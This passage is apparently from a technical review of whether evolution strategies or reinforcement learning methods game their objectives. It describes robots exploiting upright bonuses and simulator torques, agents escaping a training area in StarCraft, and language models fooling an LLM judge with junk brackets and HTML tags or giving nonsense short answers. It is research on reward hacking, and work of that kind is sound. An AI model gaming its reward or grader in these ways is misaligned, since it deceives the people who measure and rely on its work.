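Pagliuca and colleagues then wrote new rewards to suit the evolution strategy. At first they rewarded only speed towards the target, which was enough for Hopper and Walker2D. HalfCheetah failed to use all its joints in some runs, so they restored the penalty of 0.1 for each joint at its limit. Ant sometimes slid forward and fell, or stayed still, until they added an upright bonus of 0.01, a hundredth of the standard value, and a stall penalty with a weight of −0.01, a tenth of the standard value.

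On Humanoid, the evolution strategy found a new exploit. The robot pushed its joints past their limits for several steps, while the simulator applied an opposing torque to bring them back. The robot then reversed its motors so that their torque added to the simulator's. This launched it towards the target in a physically impossible jump, and then it fell over. Pagliuca and colleagues closed the exploit by penalising the robot for pushing joints past their limits. They also raised the upright bonus to 0.75 and added a small penalty for facing away from the target. With these changes, the humanoid learned to walk in most runs.

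PPO did much worse with the finished rewards than with the standard ones on every robot except Humanoid. Hopper and Walker2D never began to improve. HalfCheetah and Ant improved at first and then got worse. Humanoid was also the only robot whose finished reward still had a large upright bonus.

These results resemble the crossover in which the pairing of optimiser and objective determines the outcome, but only in how well the robots walked. PPO failed to learn from the new rewards, but it did not game them. The procedure also favoured the evolution strategy, because Pagliuca and colleagues ran that method, looked at what went wrong and patched the reward. An optimiser may therefore fail to game a reward because the designers debugged the reward with that optimiser. Pagliuca and colleagues tested PPO only after closing the joint-limit exploit, so nobody knows whether PPO would have found it.

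### Why heavy action noise might block an exploit

Pagliuca and colleagues suggest that PPO avoided the standing-still exploit because of its action noise. A robot whose motors jerk at random on every step cannot freeze in a pose. To keep collecting the bonus, it has to learn to recover its balance, a skill it needs before it can walk. This would also explain the results with the new rewards. Without a large bonus, a noisy robot earns nothing for learning to balance, while a deterministic robot can learn to walk without mastering balance first.

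The same reasoning applies to any exploit that requires a long sequence of exact actions. Suppose an exploit takes 200 steps and one wrong action ruins it. The policy already prefers the right action at every step, but noise makes it slip 5% of the time. The chance of completing the sequence is

$$(1-0.05)^{200} \approx 0.000035$$

Each attempt has a 0.0035% chance of success, or about one in 28,500. A training run of 50 million steps allows 250,000 attempts, of which about nine would succeed. An evolution strategy draws its parameter noise only once per episode, so a perturbed copy either carries out the whole sequence or doesn't. If a tenth of the copies still succeed, each generation of 40 contains about four successes for the update to reinforce.

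However, PPO's noise usually shrinks during training. At a slip rate of 1% per step, 13% of attempts at the exploit would succeed, and at 0.1%, 82% would. Suppose the exploit gives ten times the reward of ordinary play, a failed attempt gives none, and slips don't reduce the reward from ordinary play. The exploit then has the higher average reward once the slip rate falls below about 1.1%. By then the policy may have settled on ordinary play, and with so few slips left it will rarely do anything else.

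The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that one slip is fatal. If the policy can correct an isolated slip and fails only when two come in a row, about 62% of attempts succeed even at a 5% slip rate. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts, retells a well-known case in which the agent could correct its slips. A reinforcement learning agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled in a lagoon and repeatedly knocked over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored 20% more than human players on average. This exploit depends on timing, but the agent could see the targets and adjust its course, so a stray action reduced its score only slightly.

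Action noise should therefore be a serious obstacle only to exploits that take many steps and in which a single mistake forfeits the reward. Standing still fits this description only in part, because the robot earns the bonus at every step. If it stands for 100 steps and then falls, it has still earned some reward, and PPO can reinforce the actions that kept it upright.

### Fixed positions in Centipede and Breakout

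Milano and Nolfi (2022), in *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods*, found a similar contrast in two Atari games. In Centipede the player shoots at creatures coming down the screen, and in Breakout the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. They ran OpenAI-ES, an evolution strategy, and PPO five times on each game and recorded where the trained players spent their time. Players trained with OpenAI-ES moved to one spot and stayed there for most of the game. Those trained with PPO moved around, and in Breakout they learned to intercept the ball from different positions.

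Milano and Nolfi argue that PPO cannot use the fixed-position strategy because its action noise keeps pushing the player off the spot. Parameter noise does less damage to such a strategy. A perturbed copy of the policy may stop in a slightly different place, but it stays there, and its score reflects how good that position is.

Whether staying put helped depended on the game. In Centipede, it scored higher than anything PPO found. In Breakout, it scored poorly and kept the evolution strategy from finding a better behaviour, so PPO scored higher. These experiments show that two optimisers can reach different behaviours on the same objective, and that either one can score higher. They are weaker evidence about gaming the objective, because a player that gets a high score in Centipede from one position has arguably played the game well.

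### What TD3 and SAC do to the explanation

If a deterministic policy were enough to produce standing still, TD3 should do it too. TD3 learns a deterministic policy alongside two networks that estimate how much reward each action will lead to. SAC is a similar method with a stochastic policy, which earns extra credit for keeping its actions random. Milano and Nolfi trained all four methods with and without the upright bonus, ten times in each condition, and measured how far the robots travelled. On Hopper and Walker2D, the results were as follows:

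| Method | Trained policy | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-ES | deterministic or nearly so | walks | stands still |
| PPO | stochastic | falls after a few steps | walks |
| TD3 | deterministic | fails on Walker2D and in some Hopper runs | walks farther than without it |
| SAC | stochastic | walks in most runs | walks about as far, with less variation |

With the bonus, TD3 behaved like PPO even though its trained policy is deterministic. This rules out the simplest version of the explanation, but a version based on noise during training is still possible, because TD3 trains with a good deal of it. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), which introduced TD3, adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each action while TD3 gathers experience. When TD3 estimates the value of future actions, it adds further noise, with a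 standard deviation of 0.2 and a cap of 0.5 in either direction. It adds no noise during testing.

The second kind of noise is meant to keep a deterministic policy from overfitting to narrow peaks in the estimated value, where the estimate is high for one exact action and low for its neighbours. Averaging over nearby actions lowers such peaks and favours actions that still work when disturbed. *OffCon³* (2021), a comparison of TD3 and SAC, concludes that TD3 gathers data and estimates values with policies that are in fact stochastic, which makes it closer to SAC than its deterministic policy suggests. TD3's exploration noise has ten times the standard deviation of the noise in Pagliuca and colleagues' evolution strategy. A pose that a small jolt would topple could therefore score well under the evolution strategy and badly under TD3.

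SAC is harder to explain. It walked in most runs without the bonus, when it should have failed if stochastic policies need the bonus to learn balance, while TD3 often failed. Milano and Nolfi conclude that the methods also differ in how well they explore, whether or not their policies are stochastic. Their comparison varied other things too. For these two robots, PPO's networks had layers of 256 neurons and the evolution strategy's had layers of 64. The evolution strategy also learns from the total score of an episode, while the other three methods assign credit to individual actions.

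TD3 learns to stand still if the bonus is large enough. Reda and colleagues trained it on PyBullet's Walker2D with three sizes of bonus, ten times each. With no bonus, the robot fell forward; with a bonus of 1, it walked; and with a bonus of 5, it balanced without taking a step. The optimiser and its noise were the same throughout, so whether TD3 exploited the bonus depended only on the objective. When trained with the evolution strategy, the robot already stood still at a bonus of 1. Both methods found the exploit on this task, and the choice of method seems to affect only how large the bonus must be.

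On a fourth task, Bipedal Hardcore, the optimiser made even less difference. All four of Milano and Nolfi's methods learned to walk without the bonus and travelled less far with it.

How the policy controls the joints also affects whether the robot learns to stand still. In the standard set-up, the policy sets the torque on each joint. Reda and colleagues also tried having the policy set target angles, with a controller supplying the torque to reach them. A policy can then hold a pose by giving the same output at every step, and TD3 became more prone to standing still. To counter this, they doubled the exploration noise to 0.2 for most robots. For Walker2D, they first trained the robot from a wider range of starting poses. The extra noise fits the idea that noise discourages standing still, although they added it as a fix and not as a test of that idea.

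### Changing only the noise

Comparing PPO with an evolution strategy changes many things at once, so a better test keeps the method and changes only its noise. Milano and Nolfi did this with OpenAI-ES on PyBullet's Hopper, Walker2D and Humanoid. They trained deterministic policies, policies with action noise of 0.01, and policies with PPO's kind of noise, which starts with a standard deviation near 1. The small noise improved performance on Hopper and Humanoid and made no significant difference on Walker2D. The large noise worsened performance on all three.

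The evolution strategy therefore performs badly with the amount of action noise that PPO routinely handles. However, Milano and Nolfi measured the robots' performance and did not count how many stood still. Heavy noise may have both removed the exploit and made walking too hard to learn.

*Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (2017) reports a cleaner comparison with the opposite result. It trained DDPG, the predecessor of TD3, on MuJoCo's HalfCheetah task, where the robot earns reward for running. With noise in the actions, DDPG soon settled on flipping the robot onto its back and wriggling forward. It began the same way with noise in the parameters, but kept trying alternatives and soon found a gait that scored much higher. Making the action noise similar from one step to the next helped much less. The researchers tested the policies without noise, so the difference lay in what each had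 learned.

Parameter noise thus helped a robot escape a bad habit on HalfCheetah, while the evolution strategy's robots stayed trapped in one, probably because the objectives differed. Mania and colleagues point out that an upright bonus steers the search away from policies that fall early, even though the search has to pass through such policies to reach walking. A copy that leans forward and falls after 50 steps loses the bonus for the remaining 950. MuJoCo's HalfCheetah has no upright bonus and its episodes do not end when it falls, so a copy that tries a different gait loses much less reward.

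Parameter noise also lowers the scores of some delicate behaviours. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) compares two policy-gradient methods, GPOMDP with noise in the actions and PGPE with noise in the parameters. Let $J_D$ be a policy's average score without noise, and $J_A$ and $J_P$ its average scores with action noise and parameter noise. On three MuJoCo robots, the gap between $J_D$ and the noisy score grew with the amount of noise for both methods. An exploit loses most of its value in $J_A$ if it needs exact actions, and in $J_P$ if it needs exact parameters. The two kinds of noise therefore filter out different exploits, and neither is safer in general.

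### Exploits that a stray action can trigger

Action noise helps the search find exploits that need only one unusual action. If a policy takes a particular odd action with a probability of 0.1% at each step, it will do so at least once in 18% of 200-step episodes:

$$1-(1-0.001)^{200} \approx 0.18$$

A stochastic policy that gives an odd action a small chance at each of many steps is almost certain to try it within a few dozen episodes. If the payoff is large and immediate, a policy gradient can then reinforce the action. A deterministic policy always makes the same choice in the same situation, so an evolution strategy that uses deterministic policies will try the odd action only if some perturbation of the parameters produces it. In language models, the sampling temperature similarly controls how often the model tries something unusual.

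An exploit is easiest to keep when later random actions cannot undo it. Dharna and colleagues describe early experiments with StarCraft II, a strategy game in which a team of reinforcement learning agents controlled an army. Rewards rose as hoped, but the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled their units. The game's fairly competent built-in player then took over and fought the battle for them. Leaving the area took several moves in the right direction, so one stray action was not enough. But once the units were outside, noise in the agents' actions could no longer undo the exploit. The researchers removed it by changing how the software treated the boundary.

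Noise can also move a policy away from doing nothing. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) discusses Mountain Car, where a car has to reach the top of a hill. The reward penalises energy use, so a car that stays put scores better than one that moves but fails to reach the top. This is the standing-still problem again, and the paper recommends larger action noise so that the car reaches the parts of the task where the real reward is. But in many of the environments it tested, policies that wandered more widely learned less well, and the best type of noise depended on the environment, so it does not recommend larger noise everywhere.

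### Random action repeats in Atari games

A designer can also put noise into the environment, where it affects every optimiser. Atari games are deterministic in their original form, so the same sequence of button presses always gives the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) shows how an algorithm called the Brute can exploit this by finding sequences of actions that score well and replaying them without reacting to the screen. As a remedy, the paper proposes *sticky actions*, which give the game a fixed probability at each step of ignoring the player's new action and repeating the previous one. In tests on five games, sticky actions distinguished the Brute from reinforcement learning methods whose policies respond to the game.

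An older precaution, starting each game with a random number of idle steps, is less effective. *First return, then explore* (2020) notes that the game is still deterministic after the idle steps, so an agent can still rely on frame-exact timing that no human could reproduce reliably.

Sticky actions disrupt exploits most when they need many precisely timed changes of action. If the environment repeats the previous action with 25% probability and an exploit requires ten changes, each on an exact frame, all ten happen on time in only 5.6% of attempts. A repeat has no effect if the policy would have chosen the same action anyway, so a policy that stays in one spot and holds down one button loses almost nothing.

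Sticky actions also hurt ordinary play, but usually not enough to prevent learning. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for reinforcement learning, compares two Q-learning methods, DQN and Rainbow, with and without sticky actions. Scores typically fell with sticky actions, though Rainbow's rose on Space Invaders, and Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN. This work is evidence that sticky actions hinder memorised sequences and, by extension, exploits that depend on exact timing, but none of it measured how often agents gamed the score.

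Randomness in the environment can also hinder an evolution strategy for a reason unrelated to exploits. Milano and Nolfi trained PPO and OpenAI-ES on Slime Volley, a simple volleyball game in which the direction and speed of the opening ball vary at random. PPO soon learned to play well, but OpenAI-ES failed. Early in training, a copy's score depended mostly on whether the ball happened to start towards its own side, so scores were a poor guide to which parameters were better. PPO's learned baseline removes much of that luck. When Milano and Nolfi made every second launch mirror the one before it, the evolution strategy learned the game too. If random action repeats stopped an evolution strategy from gaming a score, the cause could be that the exploit no longer works reliably, or that the scores have become too noisy for the method to learn much at all.

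## How the smoothness of the reward landscape decides which exploits can be reached

Random noise affects which behaviours an optimiser tries, and it also changes the surface that the optimiser climbs. Researchers call this surface the *reward landscape*. Each point on it represents a setting of the policy's parameters, and the height at that point is the policy's score. An exploit may be a broad hill, a thin spike or a peak beyond a flat plain, and its shape affects which methods can reach it.

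### An evolution strategy climbs a blurred landscape

Let $F(\theta)$ be the score of the policy with parameters $\theta$. An evolution strategy surrounds $\theta$ with a cloud of perturbed copies. The average score of that cloud is

$$F_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\bigr]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the random noise and $\sigma$ sets the width of the cloud. The evolution strategy's update, as its derivation showed, is an estimate of the slope of this average. The method therefore follows the slope of $F_\sigma$, not of $F$.

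Salimans and colleagues compare this to a Gaussian blur, which softens a photograph by mixing each point with its surroundings. *Structured Evolution with Compact Architectures for Scalable Policy Optimization* (2018) notes that the blurred score has a slope everywhere, even where the original does not, and tends to lead to flatter solutions. This holds even for pass-or-fail scores. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, cite a limit of $2/\sigma^2$ on how sharply the blurred surface can bend, so doubling the noise $\sigma$ cuts the limit to a quarter.

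A policy gradient smooths the landscape too, by averaging over sampled actions, so a small change in the parameters shifts the action probabilities slightly instead of switching actions abruptly. But this average covers the actions of a single policy, so a policy can score well even if its neighbours in parameter space score badly. The smoothing also weakens as the policy becomes more certain of its actions, whereas the noise scale $\sigma$ stays fixed in the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues.

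### Ridges, gaps and peaks in two dimensions

In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) built landscapes with two parameters to show what the blur does. They compared the evolution strategy with a point climber, which uses tiny steps to measure the slope at its current position and then moves uphill.

| Landscape | Evolution strategy with wide noise | With less noise, or a point climber |
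|---|---|---|
| Narrowing Path: a ridge that gets higher and thinner | stops part of the way along (σ = 0.12) | gets further as the noise shrinks; the point climber reaches the end |
| Gradient Gap: a slope with a strip of zero score across it | crosses the strip (σ = 0.18) | stops at the strip |
| Fleeting Peaks: a series of small peaks on the way to the highest ground | passes over them (σ = 0.16) | hops from peak to peak and sticks on the last (σ = 0.048), or sticks on the first (σ = 0.002) |
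| Donut: a hill with a zero-scoring hole at its summit | settles in the middle of the hole (σ = 0.16) | settles beside the hole (σ = 0.04) or right at its edge (σ = 0.002) |

The evolution strategy crosses the gap because some of its copies land on the far side and score well there. To check this, Lehman and colleagues removed the high-reward area beyond the gap, and the evolution strategy stayed where it was. They also gave the point climber momentum, a common technique that keeps an optimiser moving in its recent direction. With enough momentum it crossed the gap, but it also moved into the empty region when there was no high-reward area on the other side.

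On the Donut landscape, the evolution strategy does what its formula implies, even though the centre of its cloud of perturbed copies scores zero. The average score is high because most of the cloud lies on the high ring around the hole. Designers normally keep the centre as the trained policy, so a policy could pass an inspection for exploits even if many of the copies that shaped it were using one. The gaming rate would then depend on whether the inspector counted the centre or the copies.

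### Robustness in a simulated humanoid

The preference for broad regions of the landscape also appears in a network with about 167,000 weights. Lehman and colleagues trained MuJoCo's humanoid with three methods: the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues, the genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues, and TRPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update moves the policy. They took ten networks from each method, all scoring around 6,000, and measured each network's score over 1,000 trials. They then made 1,000 copies of each network, perturbed with noise of 0.02, and ran each copy 100 times. They defined a network's robustness as the median score of its copies divided by its own score.

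The evolution strategy's networks were significantly more robust than those of the other two methods (p < 0.01). The strategy trained with noise of 0.02, which Salimans and colleagues had picked for performance. The genetic algorithm trained with noise of 0.00224, about a ninth as much, because larger mutations destabilised it. Its networks were less robust than the evolution strategy's even when Lehman and colleagues perturbed them by that smaller amount.

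TRPO's networks were also more robust than the genetic algorithm's, although TRPO never perturbs its parameters, so the difference in robustness is not simply between evolution and reinforcement learning. Robustness seems to come from averaging over neighbours. A genetic algorithm with elitism does not do this, so it should be better at keeping a fragile exploit. The humanoid test does not show this directly, because it measured how well networks kept their scores and did not look for exploits.

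The amount of noise, $\sigma$, matters as much as the algorithm. When $\sigma$ is small enough, an evolution strategy behaves like the point climber. Some related methods adjust $\sigma$ during training, so they could in principle shrink the cloud of samples to fit a narrow peak. Lehman and colleagues leave open how strongly such methods favour robust networks.

### Wide exploits and narrow ones

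These landscapes suggest that blurring makes some exploits easier to reach and others harder. The optimiser can reach a broad exploit across a flat gap if its cloud of copies is wide enough to span the gap. A narrow exploit becomes harder to find because most of the copies around it miss it, which lowers their average reward.

A one-dimensional example shows by how much. Suppose an exploit scores 10, but only within an interval 0.01 wide, and the score everywhere around it is zero. With the cloud centred on this spike, the blurred score is 10 times the share of copies that land on it:

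$$F_\sigma = 10\times P\bigl(|\sigma\epsilon|<0.005\bigr)$$

| Noise σ | Copies that land on the spike | Blurred score at its centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 38% | 3.8 |
| 0.002 | 99% | 9.9 |

Suppose the landscape also has a hill elsewhere, several units wide, on which honest behaviour scores 1. Blurring leaves the middle of this hill at about 1 for all three noise levels. An evolution strategy with noise of 0.1 gets a higher average from the honest hill, while one with noise of 0.01 gets a higher average from the exploit. The switch happens at a noise level of about 0.04, with no change to the objective or the algorithm.

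Blurring also spreads the spike out, which makes it easier to find. If the search starts 0.2 away with noise of 0.1, about one copy in 185 lands on the spike, which is enough to make the blurred surface slope slightly up towards it. With noise of 0.01, the spike is 20 standard deviations away, so in practice no copy will land there. The wider noise can therefore lead the search to this exploit but does little to keep it there. Noise of 0.01 could keep the search on the spike once it arrived, but won't find it from that distance.

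Blurring also favours an exploit when the exploit works over a broad region of parameters and the intended behaviour needs precise ones. Standing still may have been such an exploit for the robots that Pagliuca and colleagues trained with an evolution strategy, since many slightly different postures earn the same bonus. Nobody has measured how wide that region is.

### What more dimensions do

An exploit is harder to find when it constrains more of the policy's parameters. If the spike requires two parameters to lie within 0.005 of their ideal values, noise of 0.1 puts 0.16% of the copies on it (4% of 4%). The blurred score falls from 0.4 with one such parameter to 0.016 with two and about 0.0006 with three. Adding a million parameters that don't affect the exploit changes none of these figures. Salimans and colleagues similarly argue that the difficulty of learning with an evolution strategy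 depends on the problem's intrinsic dimension, which can be much smaller than the number of parameters.

Language models seem to have a great many directions that hardly affect a given task. Hoy and colleagues derive how far an evolution strategy should drift if the landscape were completely flat. After $T$ steps with learning rate $\alpha$, $N$ copies and $d$ parameters, the expected squared distance from the start is

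$$\frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}$$

The run on the Countdown puzzle used a learning rate of 0.00075, 100 steps, 30 copies and about four billion parameters. For these values, the formula predicts a distance of about 87, and the trained network had moved 87.3. Random drift would therefore produce almost all of this movement.

That drift can do damage that the objective does not measure. When Hoy and colleagues trained the model on four tasks in turn, its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and rose slightly with GRPO. This was not an exploit, because forgetting general knowledge earned no reward. But moving in a direction that barely changes the objective may still affect how well the model meets the intended goal.

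A cloud in four billion dimensions is also very narrow in any one direction. With the noise of 0.0015 that Hoy and colleagues used, each copy lies about 95 units from the centre, because tiny changes to billions of parameters add up, but a typical copy moves only 0.0015 in any one chosen direction. GRPO's solution to Countdown lay 1 unit from the start, which is nearly 670 standard deviations of the noise in the direction of that solution. The cloud can therefore span a gap like the one in two dimensions only if the gap is a few thousandths of a unit across, or if many directions lead to the other side.

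A region of low reward may not always separate the solutions that different optimisers find. Hoy and colleagues interpolated linearly between the parameters of a network trained with an evolution strategy and those of one trained with GRPO, and found no sharp drop in accuracy. The same test on a network that games its objective and one that does not would show whether a region of low reward separates them.

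### When one copy scores a million

A large enough payoff could outweigh the effect of blurring. If the spike in the example scored a million instead of 10, its blurred score at a noise level of 0.1 would be about 40,000, far above the score of 1 for honest behaviour. A single copy that landed on the spike by chance might then move the whole cloud towards the exploit.

Standardising the scores limits this pull. If one of 30 copies scores high and the rest do not, its standardised score (z-score) is about 5.4, the maximum possible for 30 scores, however large its payoff. With the learning rate that Hoy and colleagues used, half the noise level, this score moves the centre about 9% of the way to that copy. A raw score of a million would move the centre nearly 17,000 times the distance to the copy, far past the exploit.

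The cap makes an exploit's influence depend more on how often copies find it than on how much reward it gives. Suppose one copy in 3,000 finds it. In a run of 300 generations with 30 copies each, copies will find it about three times, and those three generations will move the policy no more than ordinary ones do. With raw scores, they would outweigh all the others. If a third of the copies find the exploit in every generation, the cap doesn't protect against it, because those copies together steer every update.

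Dividing every score by the same standard deviation shortens the update without changing its direction, so a single outlier still largely determines the direction of its generation's update. The differences among the other 29 copies have almost no effect. With ranking, those differences still affect the update. A copy that scores a million gets first place, but second place still counts for more than third. Salimans and colleagues use ranks partly to remove the influence of outliers, and report that this makes the evolution strategy less likely to fall into local optima early in training.

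Standardising also has a drawback, because it magnifies small differences as well as shrinking large ones. If 29 copies tie and one scores a thousandth of a point more through a quirk of the grader, that copy also gets 5.4. Cho and Han studied an extreme case with only two pairs of copies, where the copies in each pair were perturbed in opposite directions. They standardised the two within-pair score differences. If the two differences are unequal, this always gives +1 and −1, however large or small the gap between them.

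Cho and Han trained three language models on two tasks this way, grading each answer as right or wrong. With standardised scores, accuracy collapsed towards zero in all six combinations. With raw scores, none collapsed, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose to about 55% on school mathematics problems. They explain that raw updates shrink when the copies score nearly the same, while standardised updates stay the same size and become a random walk. The collapse was a failure to learn, not gaming, and it should affect populations of 30 much less.

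### Whether exploits are narrow

The blur protects against gaming only if exploits tend to be narrower than intended behaviour. Qiu and colleagues proposed that they are, arguing that a lone hacked solution usually has few good solutions around it. This would explain why their evolution strategy did not game a reward for short answers when GRPO sometimes did. They also suggest that the blur helps with the jagged landscapes of language models, but say that direct evidence is still missing.

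The definition of an exploit doesn't imply that it is fragile. An exploit differs from a good solution in not being what the designer wanted, and the optimiser has no access to what the designer wanted. For example, a program that always returns an empty list is simpler than one that sorts, and there are probably more ways to write it.

Some evidence that exploits are often narrow comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained language models with a variant of GRPO and added a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, which steers training away from steep ground and towards flat maxima. In one experiment, models solved school mathematics problems, and a small language model with access to the correct answer graded them. Without the penalty, a model with half a billion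 parameters learned to fool the judge with excess brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's scores climbed while the true accuracy fell. The table gives accuracy on test problems:

| Training with the judge's scores | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Penalty for moving away from the starting model | 24.2% | 55.5% |
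| Penalty on steepness | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The gradient also grew as the smaller model began to fool the judge. By itself, this is weak evidence of a narrow peak, because a policy gradient is large whenever an exploit is spreading quickly. Ackermann and colleagues measured narrowness more directly in a different training run, on summarising Reddit posts. At each of several points in the run, they perturbed the model's parameters 32 times and recorded the largest drop in reward. In the later part of each training phase, the drops became smaller, and the reward model that graded the summaries became more accurate on the model's current output.

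These results support the idea that preferring flat regions of the reward landscape reduces gaming, but they do not show that evolution is necessary for that reduction. Ackermann and colleagues obtained the benefit within reinforcement learning by changing one term in the update. Their mathematical argument assumes that the true reward changes gradually between similar outputs. They acknowledge that their penalty could cause reward hacking if the objective had flat but wrong maxima, although they saw none in their experiments.

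### A landscape that is flat for one method only

A landscape can also be too flat to climb. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this in language models that learn from a *reward model*, a network trained on people's preferences to score outputs. They define the *reward variance* as the variance of the scores across the outputs that the current policy produces. If all likely outputs score about the same, the variance is low and the policy gradient almost vanishes. Its rate of change is also small, so the gradient cannot recover quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

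$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold.

The landscape is flat in this way when exploits are rare. If an exploit scores 1, everything else scores 0 and the policy uses the exploit with probability $p$, the reward variance is $p(1-p)$, the same expression that governs the speed of learning in Williams's two-action case. The landscape therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward. Razin and colleagues prove that training with the same reward model can be fast for one starting policy and arbitrarily slow for another, because the second hardly ever produces the output that the reward model scores above the rest. The exploit that a grader scores highest could likewise be easy for one language model to learn and nearly unreachable for another.

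Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several reward models, adjusted to a common scale. The reward variance correlated at 0.98 with how much the training reward rose in the first pass through the data. One reward model ranked every pair of outputs correctly but gave them similar scores, with a variance of 0.11 against 0.31 to 0.63 for the less accurate ones. Training on it raised the true reward more slowly than training on the others. But with long enough training, the less accurate reward models could make the true reward fall again.

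Best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ outputs from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest score, can find exploits even when the reward landscape is nearly flat, because it uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-n. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.500 and an exploit scores 0.501. Best-of-n will pick the exploit whenever the sample contains one, just as it would if the scores were 0 and 1. For a plain policy gradient, the update is a thousand times smaller with a gap of 0.001 than with a gap of 1.

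Standardising the rewards, as GRPO does, removes a difference in scale like this one, but it cannot help if the exploit never appears in the sample. Standardising also magnifies any random error in the scores. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues multiplied the rewards by a constant and found that the same trends remained.

An evolution strategy depends on differences in score between perturbed copies of a policy, not between outputs of the same policy. A perturbed copy may produce an output that the current policy almost never would, so a region of the reward landscape that is flat for a policy gradient could still have a slope for an evolution strategy. The landscape is flat for an evolution strategy where the copies' scores tie. Cho and Han measured how often this happens by perturbing a seven-billion-parameter language model in opposite directions and counting the mathematics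 problems that each copy solved. With four problems per comparison, 49.5% of the pairs tied and so gave the search no direction, compared with 13% when they used 32 problems.

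## A test on language models trained to give short answers

For language models, the claim that evolution leads to less gaming of the objective than reinforcement learning rests mainly on one experiment. Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions briefly, using either an evolution strategy or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They rewarded brevity without checking whether the answers were right.

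### A reward that ignores the content of the answer

Qiu and colleagues wrote down the shortest correct answer $s$ to each question and gave the model's answer $y$ the reward

$$R = -\bigl|\text{len}(y) - \text{len}(s)\bigr|$$

where len is the number of characters. The best possible reward is zero, for an answer of exactly the right length. Training used only two questions. One asked for 3 + 5, with the reference answer "8". The other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, with the reference answer "No". Eight other questions served as the test, such as the capital of France and the number of days in a week.

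The intended goal was a short, correct answer, but any single character scores as high as the correct answer "8". Short nonsense is therefore an exploit, but an optimiser can also reach the maximum score with a short correct answer.

The evolution strategy tried 30 perturbed copies of the model per iteration, and GRPO sampled 30 answers per question. Each run lasted 1,000 iterations, and there were four runs per setting. Some GRPO runs also had a penalty on *KL divergence*, a measure of how far a trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. With this penalty, GRPO maximises

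$$\text{reward} - \beta \times \text{KL divergence}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Qiu and colleagues tried $\beta = 0$ and ten values from 0.01 to 1. The evolution strategy had no penalty, and they ran it at three noise levels.

The table shows the settings with an average test reward above 0.85. A reward of 1 means a perfect length and 0 means an error of 2,000 characters. The ± figures are standard deviations.

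| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Nonsense answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | in some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | in some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | none observed |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | none observed |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | none observed |
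| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | none observed |

With no penalty or only the weakest, models trained with GRPO sometimes gave short answers made of meaningless symbols. Models trained with the evolution strategy got a similar reward without doing this, and their rewards varied much less from run to run.

### Why parameter noise might avoid the nonsense

Qiu and colleagues offer two main explanations. First, GRPO draws every token (a word or part of a word) at random, so each position in an answer is another chance to produce a stray symbol. If the answer then ends early, it earns a high reward and the update reinforces it. Assuming every iteration used both questions, a GRPO run sampled 60,000 answers, so a nonsense answer with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear about six times even if training never made it more likely.

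With an evolution strategy, if the copies answer deterministically, a copy gives a nonsense answer only if its parameters favour one. When Qiu and colleagues trained a smaller model on Sudoku, the copies answered deterministically because they used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

Random sampling explains how GRPO finds nonsense answers, but not why training would make them more likely than "8", which earns the same reward. In the equation that Shang and colleagues analysed, when two answers earn the same reward, the more probable one gains probability faster. A model that starts out more likely to reply "8" than "#" should therefore end up replying "8", unless chance makes "#" more likely early in training. Such chance differences would fit a result in which some runs hacked and others with the same settings did not.

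The second explanation is that the blurred objective penalises an isolated hacked solution because few of its neighbours score well. I find this less convincing for short nonsense. The reward stays the same when a perturbation changes "#" to "%", or "8" to "7". The blur would favour correct answers only if perturbed models that give nonsense are worse at stopping after a character or two. This is possible, but nobody has tested it.

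Qiu and colleagues describe evolution strategies as inherently less susceptible to reward hacking than gradient-based methods, and infer that models trained this way are less likely to lose their ethical guardrails. They admit that they lack direct evidence for their account of the smoothed landscape. In support of the claim, they cite this experiment and the work of Lehman and colleagues on simulated humanoids, but Lehman and colleagues measured robustness to perturbation, not gaming. Qiu and colleagues repeated the claim in their slides for the 2026 ICML conference. The walking robots are a counterexample to any inherent advantage, since they stood still to collect a bonus when trained with an evolution strategy but walked when trained with PPO.

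### How strong the evidence is

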